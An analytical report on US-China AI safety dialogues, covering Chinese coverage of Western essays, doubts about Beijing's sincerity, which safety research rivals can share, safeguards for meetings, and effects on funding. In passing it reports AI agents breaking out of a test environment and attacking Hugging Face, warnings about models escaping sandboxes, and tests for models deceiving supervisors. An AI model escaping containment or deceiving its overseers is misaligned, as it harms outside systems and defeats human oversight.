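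Outside government, many Chinese readers know the Western arguments. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese texts about four Western essays, including Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. Duff estimates that more than a million people read coverage of each of these two essays. The writers took no position in 85% of the texts.

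Duff describes this coverage as serious and sympathetic, but summarising an essay neutrally doesn't mean agreeing with it, and most of the coverage appeared in technology and finance outlets. State-affiliated coverage was thin, with one state outlet covering two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussing a third. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the study under the supervision of Oliver Guest, who favours track II talks, but critics can also use some of Duff's figures. All four essays dealt with rivalry between the United States and China, but only 43% of the Chinese texts mentioned it. One financial outlet translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

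Duff thinks editors probably censored themselves, since the originals appear to be freely accessible in China. A Chinese engineer who read only the translation would learn why Amodei fears AI but not why he fears China's government. An American who assumed the engineer had read the full essay would make a small version of the mistake that critics complain about.

Representative Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, evidently thinks the question is still open. In late September 2026 he asked the director of national intelligence to assess what Xi and the Party understand about catastrophic AI risks, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. The public record shows that loss of control has become an official concern in China, but not how much weight Xi gives it when he has to choose between safety and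 catching up with the United States.

### Would Beijing act on the fear?

Critics have a stronger case here. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, China's delegates wanted relief from export controls rather than the technical discussion of extreme risks that the Americans had come for. Singer (2026) concludes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks brought no meaningful progress. The governments did not resume direct talks on AI safety for two years.

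A dialogue group that had promised Washington an exchange between scientists in Geneva would have badly misjudged Beijing. But one meeting is limited evidence about Beijing's sincerity. The Chinese delegation may partly have reflected which ministry deals with Americans, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that observers usually treat these talks as a problem of trust and strategy and pay less attention to bureaucracy. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also credits the meeting with a later agreement.

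Chinese companies have a poor record as well. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to assess severe risks and explain publicly how they would manage them. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the summer of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* It comes from the same team as the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, who sympathise with China's safety experts and so had little reason to exaggerate the failure. They add that compliance was also patchy in other countries. DeepSeek signed the similar Chinese pledge of December 2024 but was missing when other companies renewed it the following July.

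The hostile Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay of September 2026 is weak evidence that Beijing won't slow down. Besides the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark, the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily saw a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a demand for tighter chip controls, including a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Even a Chinese government that took loss of control very seriously would probably have rejected that offer.

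Beijing's other statements that week were less hostile. On 14 September, the day the China Daily editorial appeared, TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes the editorial as saying the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". The next day the foreign ministry spokesman called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Then on 16 September the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. If officials believe that, even well-founded American warnings will have little effect on them.

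Khanna's request was a somewhat fairer test. He asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing development of the most advanced systems until safeguards caught up. None of them had replied by his deadline of 22 September. Their silence is less informative than a refusal or counter-offer would have been, because a Chinese company that answers a congressional committee about national strategy takes a political risk at home, and it might have kept quiet whatever its managers thought about safety. Khanna did not expect full answers to his next letters, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), a Spanish-language account of reporting by The Verge. Those letters asked the three companies about emergency off switches and independent inspections, and also accused them of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses.

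China's leaders have done more about AI agents. In May 2026 three government bodies issued rules that require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, has warned about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his own company's. Such work takes money and staff time, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech.

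But none of this has required Beijing to give up an advantage. TC260 says in a single sentence that development and safety deserve equal weight and that AI innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务). The Carnegie Endowment found the 2025 framework's remedies for open-model risks unsatisfying because they amounted to little more than better assessment of how flaws spread. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of the lively academic debate about AI governance seems to have limited influence on policy.

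Concordia found in May that protection against loss of control had stagnated, and it reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some companies are taking more care, though. Concordia's newsletter has since reported a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Beijing seems willing to impose safety rules that fit its plans for growth, but there is no public example yet of its leaders slowing the development of advanced AI for fear of losing control of it.

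### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Some members of the AI safety community think their colleagues make the opposite mistake. By 2023 these critics were complaining that safety advocates wrote too loosely about what "China" would do, or about "us" and "them". They think such language is partly self-fulfilling. If Americans hear often enough that China will never cooperate, they will see no point in trying, and Chinese officials who see the Americans speeding up will conclude the same. The critics also doubt that a race is worth winning if the winner's own AI system then destroys everyone.

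Events in September 2026 fit this account fairly well. The Trump administration refused to slow down because China was not slowing down, according to the Trivium podcast, while Chinese state media treated the American proposal as an attack. Each side's statements gave the other a reason to continue. American essays about an AI race also reach Chinese writers. In Duff's sample, 13 Chinese texts discussed *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American AI project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.

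It is less clear that anyone's choice of words caused the race. The State Council's plan and Xi's "strategic lever" date from 2017 and 2018, before most Western safety groups had said much about China. American export controls and the money to be made from AI would push both countries forward whatever safety advocates wrote. A group that avoids the word "race" to avoid encouraging one may also end up playing down what Chinese leaders openly say about competing. The complaint is still a useful warning against treating a prediction about Beijing as a fact. Colville's critics could fairly apply it to his claim that a reversal on open source is now impossible. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind.

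### Do talks need Beijing to be sincere?

Organisers of dialogue mostly answer the naivety charge by denying that they rely on trust. After the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026, Kelly wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that his colleagues had "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and that making common cause on a shared risk "is not a concession". He added that if Americans stay away, others will write the rules without them. The comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev that Max Tegmark drew at the Capitol rests on the same idea. Even Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had attacked the Capitol panel, used similar words about the official dialogue in November, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

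This reply is sound for some purposes. If Chinese scientists describe a method for testing whether a model will deceive its supervisors, American scientists can run the test themselves, and it will work or fail regardless of why Beijing allowed the meeting. Singer wants official talks to begin with this sort of exchange. He would refuse to relax US chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises, because then it would matter a great deal whether Beijing meant those promises.

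Warnings about accidents depend much more on good faith. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory and started attacking foreign computers, a hotline would help only if Chinese officials admitted what had happened while there was still time to respond. Based on China's handling of Covid-19, Schaefer expects Beijing to withhold the details of a serious AI incident. A group that presents a hotline as a solution should explain why officials would behave differently from how they did during the pandemic.

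An agreement to stop or slow development would not require trust if each side could check what the other was doing. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, doubts that Beijing would keep such an agreement. Khanna, who wants a treaty, asked the Chinese companies about outside inspections partly for this reason, and has suggested that experts from both countries start by working out methods of enforcement. Until such methods exist, people who support a treaty on the basis of Xi's speeches are open to the charge of naivety, but those who meet Chinese scientists to work on verification are not, because that work assumes either government might cheat.

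Colville would probably reply that Beijing gains from the meetings even if they produce no agreement, since a photograph with famous foreign scientists helps it look responsible. This is a real drawback, and it is larger when the foreigners praise Chinese policy in general terms. A group can reduce it by publishing what its Chinese partners promised and whether they did it.

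## Does talking about AI safety help the Chinese military, and how do organisers limit the risk?

Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists can do harm even if nobody there is naive about Beijing, because a method that makes AI safer can also improve weapons. For example, an American researcher at a workshop might explain an unpublished way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. A Chinese professor who wants safer AI could take the idea home, and a colleague with a defence contract could use it in software that steers drones.

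China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages transfers of civilian knowledge and technology to the military, and some of the Chinese partners are close enough to the military that they could pass on what they learn. The US government restricts exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, and one founding member of CnAISDA also serves the defence industry.

A critic who shows that a professor's university does military research has shown only how a safety method could reach the military. Sharing the method causes harm only if it is useful for something besides safety, the Chinese side does not already have it, and it improves something that the army or police use.

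### How a safety method can help an army

Safety methods often have other uses. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that get better ratings. An American company can use this method to make a chatbot refuse to help build a bomb, and a Chinese company can use it to make one repeat Party ideology. Similarly, a test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can help someone train a model to be better at them.

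Effective safety methods can also do harm by making people more willing to take risks. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. Generals who don't trust an AI system will probably keep it away from weapons. If it becomes somewhat easier to control, they may start to use it while it is still unreliable, and a mistake could then set off a crisis. American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, but officials saw a reason not to share it with Pakistan, which they feared would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks.

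Conversations can also reveal what a country's AI systems can do, and Guest and Williams describe how this could happen by accident. If a developer mentions that his company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous skill, his listeners may conclude that the models are close to having it. A participant who complains that the AI in his country's power grid is fragile would be telling a rival where to attack.

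Even filters against misuse have this problem, because the two governments define misuse differently. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a better way to block requests for weapons instructions might also help a company block political criticism.

### The Westinghouse precedent

*Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024) argues that the United States should expect Beijing to exploit any cooperation on AI safety. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote the paper after the Biden administration hinted that it wanted such cooperation.

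Their main example is the AP1000, a nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. In 2006 Beijing signed a technology agreement that put the reactor at the core of China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole technical designs and personal data from Westinghouse. By 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor, and Chinese leaders said it "made no sense" to rely on foreign technology.

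De la Bruyère and Picarsic also accuse Beijing of breaking its word on shared problems. China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea, but in 2022 other governments were still asking it to stop helping North Korea import banned petroleum products. It made climate pledges while building coal plants, and withheld information early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They also write that the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory with American funding, which is disputed. They predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in return for American technology and data, then sign agreements, break them and ask for more.

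Part of this prediction looked right two months later, when China's delegates at the Geneva talks asked for relief from export controls. But Westinghouse is a poor comparison for a scientists' meeting. Chinese organisations worked with the company for years on the product they wanted to copy, and the damage that de la Bruyère and Picarsic describe came from theft. There is much less to steal from a two-day discussion about red lines. The comparison would fit a joint laboratory or a shared computing centre better.

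Spying is still a real concern at a short meeting, since a scientist who travels to Shanghai brings a phone, a laptop and knowledge of unpublished results. Guest and Williams deliberately left espionage out of their analysis and asked others to study it, so their advice on safe topics only partly answers people who worry about theft.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic wrote about government policy and did not name any dialogue group. They allowed for some cooperation but said Beijing should have to earn it.

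### Two laboratories and 3,000 papers

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a report from December 2025, has much more direct evidence of ties between Western researchers and China's security services. Strategy Risks, a firm that studies political and corporate risks involving China, wrote it with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. The report examined two state-backed institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), the two institutions published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors.

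The provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that the lab has at least $1.25 billion in provincial funding and that its partners include six institutes of the People's Liberation Army.

SAIRI's ties are mostly to the police and the defence industry. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which Fox News describes as a defence conglomerate. The US government has sanctioned CETC, which built the policing platform that the authorities used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with a Ministry of Public Security institute responsible for technical surveillance. In 2023, SAIRI helped develop an AI system for shooting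 practice.

Some of the joint research has obvious police uses. A University of Bath programme that received $13 million of British public money listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. It worked on gait recognition, which Chinese authorities use to identify people by their walk when cameras cannot see their faces. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Zhejiang Lab on software that tracks many moving objects at once, partly with money from the US Navy's research office. Other cases are less clear, such as AlphaTracker, a tool for studying animal behaviour that SAIRI developed with several American universities. Strategy Risks points out that such software could also follow people in a crowd.

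There is strong evidence of institutional ties but weaker evidence of harm. The Human Rights Foundation writes that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, and its summary does not trace any joint method into a particular police system. The papers were public, so Chinese engineers could have read them without collaborating on them. But collaborators also learn things that never appear in a paper, such as which approaches failed. Strategy Risks also found that Western funders rarely give grants directly to the Chinese laboratories, so the usual checks don't require anyone to investigate those laboratories, even though they benefit from the work.

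This report is about universities. The projects in the published summaries are mostly about tracking, imaging and identification, not about keeping AI under control, and none of the regular Chinese participants in IDAIS leads either laboratory. SAIRI is also a different institution from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, though the two are easily confused. Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI, which Lu directs, while Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. SAIRI's police connections are therefore not evidence against Concordia or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

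Strategy Risks reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Dialogue groups do different work, but the finding should still concern them, because a group that needs Chinese guests has an even stronger reason to keep quiet about Xinjiang.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

People who favour cooperation mostly accept that some safety research would help a rival, and try to work out which. The most detailed attempt is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and two people from SAIF, which organises IDAIS. They know the subject well but also have a stake in finding areas where cooperation looks safe.

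They rate four areas of work against four dangers. Cooperation might make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, or help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area of work | Makes all advanced AI more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
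|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

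Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception, but they cite Chinese firms that promoted standards at a United Nations telecoms agency and then benefited from those standards in the Chinese market.

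Verification is also a fairly safe area for cooperation. A tool that confirms how much computing power a company used to train a model does not make the model more capable. But inspectors who visit a data centre might learn how its owners protect it, and a rival that helps to build the tool might leave a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but limited what they could see by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution agreed in advance.

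Evaluations carry more risk because a good tester has to draw out a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step", for instance, is useful in testing but also greatly improves their performance on many tasks. Guest and Williams would still discuss how to test whether a model can escape human control, because a rival has little use for a weapon it cannot control. They would be much more careful with tests of whether a model can help to build biological weapons.

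Infrastructure is the riskiest area in the table. A country could use a shared computing centre for military research, although its partners might notice.

The ratings come from reasoning and historical examples, not from records of what leaked at past meetings. Many of the low ratings also depend on participants keeping to suitable topics. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a "moderate" rating does not mean that a project is a bad idea. But they have made the argument much more specific, because a critic who thinks joint verification research would help the Chinese army can now say which of the four ratings is wrong.

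RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It prefers talks on subjects such as risk management, red lines and the experience of running a national AI safety institute. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but says a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes very fast. It still wants the two sides to start meeting now, because earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made it easier to share the nuclear locks, while a lack of contact made it harder to share them with China and Pakistan.

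The two approaches differ most over verification, technical work that RAND's preferred list would leave out. RAND's caution makes sense for devices built into advanced chips, since designing them together could reveal a lot about American hardware, but it makes less sense for software that both sides develop in public. Avoiding all verification work would also leave only agreements that rely on trust.

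### Incident reports and model internals

Two projects that both sound like safety work can be compared on the same four dangers. In the first, American and Chinese experts write a common form for reporting AI accidents, agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who should hear about it. In the second, they work together on mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings, which researchers hope will reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Bucknall and colleagues count incident standards among protocols but do not rate joint work on model internals, so the comparison must draw on other evidence.

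The accident form would not make anyone's AI more capable, because it contains no method for building anything. Research on how models work internally might make AI more capable. RAND reports that discoveries in this field have in a few cases led engineers to design systems that were more efficient but no safer. Guest and Williams add that this research seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

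Such advances could also help China more than the United States. Export controls have made advanced chips scarce for Chinese developers, so they would benefit more from a method that gets the same performance from fewer chips. This is probably the best argument against joint work on model internals. Much of the research is already public, so the extra help from joint work would come from unpublished results and practical skill.

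A completed accident form could reveal secrets, even though a blank one doesn't. If an American company reported that its model broke out of a test environment through an unknown flaw in common software, a Chinese reader would learn that the model can find such flaws, and possibly where this one is. The two sides could reduce the danger by leaving out technical details until someone has fixed the flaw.

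The risk of exposing secrets through research on model internals depends on which model researchers study. An American company would have to reveal a great deal about a private model, while studying an open Chinese model would expose little because anyone can already download it.

Neither project is completely safe from deliberate abuse. Officials could define "incident" to include politically embarrassing answers but not a loss of control, or they could fail to report the worst accidents. In the joint research, a dishonest partner could tamper with shared software. Knowledge of model internals might also be useful to the police. If researchers learned to find and remove information about nerve gas in a model, a censor might use the same method to remove information about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

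The accident-reporting form is much safer than joint research on model internals, although, like a hotline, it depends on Beijing's honesty. RAND sees a possible benefit for the United States, because Chinese officials had practical experience with incident reporting that Americans lacked. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. Joint research on model internals depends less on trust but would need much stricter limits, such as using only open models and publishing everything.

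### Where the two countries already agree

Even a safe topic can be a waste of time to discuss if the two sides have no common ground on it. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed where their judgments differed. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

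They found strong agreement that AI systems should work reliably and that users need to know more about the systems they use. Both countries also wanted to consult outside experts and to use AI to improve safety, for example by detecting cyberattacks.

American and Chinese documents showed only moderate agreement on the dangers that interest the IDAIS scientists most. The American documents often discussed chemical and biological weapons as a threat that AI could make worse. The Chinese documents mentioned these weapons less, and tended to treat them as a type of forbidden content. One state-linked think tank's tests of AI models put information about hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. The Chinese documents expressed some concern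 about AI that copies itself or escapes human control, but much less than the American documents did.

The two countries also had moderate agreement on testing models and outside audits. They had little in common on privacy, legal liability or the disclosure of information. Their differences on disclosure might be a problem for a joint accident form, which works only if both sides share information.

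Siddiqui and colleagues measured agreement, not the danger of passing on technology, so a subject on which there is agreement can still be risky to discuss. For example, they list model evaluations as an area of moderate overlap, but Bucknall and colleagues give evaluations some of their higher risk ratings. A cautious organiser would want topics that do well in both studies, such as standards for reliability, but these are not closely related to the extreme risks that the meetings are supposed to address.

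The findings also need updating. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. TC260's later safety frameworks cover loss of control much more fully, so Chinese and American experts may have more in common on that subject than they did in 2024. Siddiqui also works for SAIF, so he has the same interest in dialogue as some of the people behind the risk ratings.

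### Safeguards for a dialogue

The fullest public advice for organisers is in *International AI safety dialogues*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in the month of the first IDAIS meeting. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on the history of the Pugwash conferences and on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy, and admitted that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Fynn Heide later co-founded SAIF.

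The organisers wanted money from sources that people do not associate with a political party or with a particularly hard or soft line on China. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because it took so much money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism.

They recommended inviting people who would keep to the rules and who held differing views of the other country. They expected the Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than the Americans, but did not think this was a reason to exclude them. Organisers might leave out researchers who build the most advanced systems, unless the meeting particularly needs them. Guests from other countries could make the event look less like a private arrangement between Americans and Chinese.

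They suggested discussing general questions about safety and warned against spending much time on military uses, because talk about how powerful AI could become might persuade participants that their own country should build it faster. They also advised facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, so that officials don't suspect the scientists of conducting their own foreign policy.

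The most important safeguard against leaks is a clear rule against sharing technical details that would help build more capable AI. Guest and colleagues admitted that such details can be hard to separate from a detailed conversation about safety. They also recommended the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

They thought people should not exaggerate the danger of leaks. Scientists can already share ideas by publishing them or presenting them at conferences, and will be especially careful around rivals with ideas they want to keep secret. Other evidence supports the first point. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, so a few meetings a year are a small part of the contact between the two countries. The claim that scientists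 will guard their secrets is less convincing. People say more to colleagues they have come to like, and Guest and colleagues recommend shared meals and excursions because these build trust.

It is only partly possible to tell whether the best-known dialogue follows this advice.

| Subject | Advice from Guest and colleagues | What is public about IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Non-partisan sources | SAIF says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories; American foundations have supported it; the split of the Shanghai costs is not public |
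| Participants | A mix of views about the other country; perhaps no developers of the most advanced AI | Signatories include a chief executive and a head of research from Chinese AI companies, and an Anthropic employee |
| Topics | General safety questions, with little on military uses | Statements cover red lines, safety tests, verification and, in London, attacks by non-state actors |
| Information | No technical details that would advance AI; no attribution of remarks | Statements and signatories are public; rules for the private sessions remain unverified |
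| Place | Neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland | Two of the first five meetings took place in China |

The published statements follow the advice on topics fairly closely, and their recommendations are not technical instructions for building more powerful AI. But the statements include only what the participants agreed to publish, not everything they said. The organisers included companies that build advanced AI, despite an optional suggestion to leave them out. This is riskier because researchers at these companies know the most secrets, but they can also do the most to change how their companies behave.

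The rule that protects frank conversation also stops outsiders from checking what was said. Guest and colleagues accepted that secrecy can reduce accountability. They also thought organisers could not, and should not, hide the list of participants from governments. American security officials may therefore know more about these meetings than the public, but it is unknown whether they have found anything to worry about. The Capitol panel did not have this problem, since anyone could watch the whole discussion.

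None of the critics discussed here has documented a case of an AI safety dialogue passing a useful method to the Chinese armed forces or police. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because anyone who benefited would have no reason to announce it. It is also unverified whether SAIF or other organisers have written rules on technical information, whether anyone enforces them, and what participants do to protect their phones and computers when they travel to China.

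## Did the accusations cost the groups money or access in Washington?

No dialogue group is publicly known to have lost a grant, an invitation or a meeting in Washington because of the accusations. In the months after the Capitol panel, large funders expected to spend much more on AI safety, Max Tegmark returned to Congress to brief senators, and the Trump administration opened its own AI talks with Beijing. But a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because most of the accusations date from 2026, funders rarely explain their refusals, and a congressional office that stops answering a group's emails leaves no public record.

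### Do funders avoid groups with ties to China?

A funder that considered work with China too risky would have little reason to announce it. The most detailed public account of how a large AI safety funder chooses its grants comes from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog 2024), posted in November 2024, he tried to correct misconceptions about what his team does not fund and why. Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants, and donors make the final decision. The largest donor is the foundation Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser's colleagues also advised more than 20 others.

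Muehlhauser's account does not mention China, so it leaves open whether Good Ventures would pay for a scientists' meeting in Shanghai. The political limit he discussed concerned the American right, as Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said his team found other donors for such work. Good Ventures later agreed to consider more of it, case by case.

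He also thought it more appropriate for local funders to support some types of policy organisation outside the United States. He named no country, but if American funders applied this rule to a Beijing group such as Concordia AI, the group would have difficulty raising money, because Chinese donors give so little to AI safety. That problem existed before the accusations of 2026.

He also warned that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. His team might turn down a good project because it had other priorities that quarter or because another donor suited the project better. So if the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which organises the IDAIS meetings, failed to get its next grant, an outsider could not conclude that its Chinese contacts were the reason.

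A critic who replied to Muehlhauser was more worried about reputation. The critic estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and thought the foundation had strong opinions on matters that could affect its reputation. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, including for his own team. If the critic was right, bad publicity about China could lead one foundation, concerned about its reputation, to cut off most of a group's income. This is plausible, but neither Muehlhauser nor the critic gave an example involving China.

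### What the published grants show

The Packard Foundation's 2026 grant for IDAIS is half the size of its 2025 grant, but it may cover a shorter period. If Packard approved the 2026 grant early in the year, it did so before the Capitol panel. The reason for the smaller amount is unclear from the figures alone, but an American foundation was still willing to support meetings with Chinese scientists in 2026.

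Open Philanthropy's two recommended grants to SAIF are much weaker evidence about the effect of the accusations than a refusal to renew that support, with a stated reason, would be. Concordia is even harder to assess because it is unclear who funds its work, so there are no funding totals to compare.

Vitalik Buterin's unconditional gift protects the Future of Life Institute (FLI) well if donors become nervous. Critics could still discourage new donors, but they could not quickly force FLI to close.

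For the field as a whole, funders expected growth. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes these figures for four of them:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
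| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The figures for 2026 are expectations, and the list may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. Still, the list makes it unlikely that the accusations frightened large donors away from AI safety in general. It is very weak evidence about dialogue groups, which receive so little of the money that a funder could drop all of them and still report record spending. Open Philanthropy's two grants to SAIF, roughly $1.2 million together, would come to about 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

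Growth makes it easier for a group that loses one donor to find another. SAIF may benefit less than others because it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories and might decide that the OpenAI Foundation is too close to one.

An accusation can also create expenses for a group that loses no grants. After House Republicans asked in July for a FARA review of AI advocacy groups, a careful non-profit might have paid a lawyer to check its position under the law, or used staff time to prepare answers for journalists. These expenses would appear, if at all, in the accounts that American charities file the following year, probably under a general heading such as legal fees.

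### Tegmark's return to the Capitol

Tegmark's experience is a useful test of whether the accusations reduced access in Washington. Broadband Breakfast reported that he sat on the April panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Critics attacked both him and FLI for it. If the controversy had made him unwelcome in Congress, there should have been some sign of it by the autumn.

Instead, Senator Sanders invited him to address a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September. The other planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Cotra had investigated a breach in July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Stan, Sanders wanted senators to hear about that incident and the wider dangers of AI. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

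The briefing went ahead. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, citing NBC News, reports that Hinton told lawmakers behind closed doors that they had about a year to set meaningful limits. Afterwards he told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down".

Tegmark discussed the briefing with Fox. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the agency that approves medicines in the United States. In April, Fox News had described Sanders as "cozying up" to Chinese officials. Fox gave Tegmark a sympathetic hearing less than five months later, which suggests that the panel had not led conservative media to shun him.

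Sanders invited Hinton and Tegmark even though both had signed IDAIS statements alongside Chinese scientists. But Hinton, a Nobel laureate, can get a hearing in Congress without help from a dialogue group. Sanders had also organised the April panel, so his invitation to Tegmark shows only that an existing ally remained loyal.

Republican attendance would be a harder test, but the number of Republican senators who came is unverified. Even a low turnout would be hard to interpret, because some Republicans might have stayed away over the China row and others to avoid Sanders, who was preparing a bill to pause AI development. The midterm elections were also less than two months away.

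The September programme also differed from the April one in having no speakers from China. Sanders may have wanted to avoid a second row, but a simpler explanation is that the senators wanted to know how an American company had lost control of its agents, which Cotra had studied.

### What House members asked for

On 18 September, two days after the briefing, 29 House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to begin sustained talks with China on AI safety. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the group. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their four requests:

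- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for emergencies and unusual events
- measures to stop advanced AI capabilities from spreading to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers

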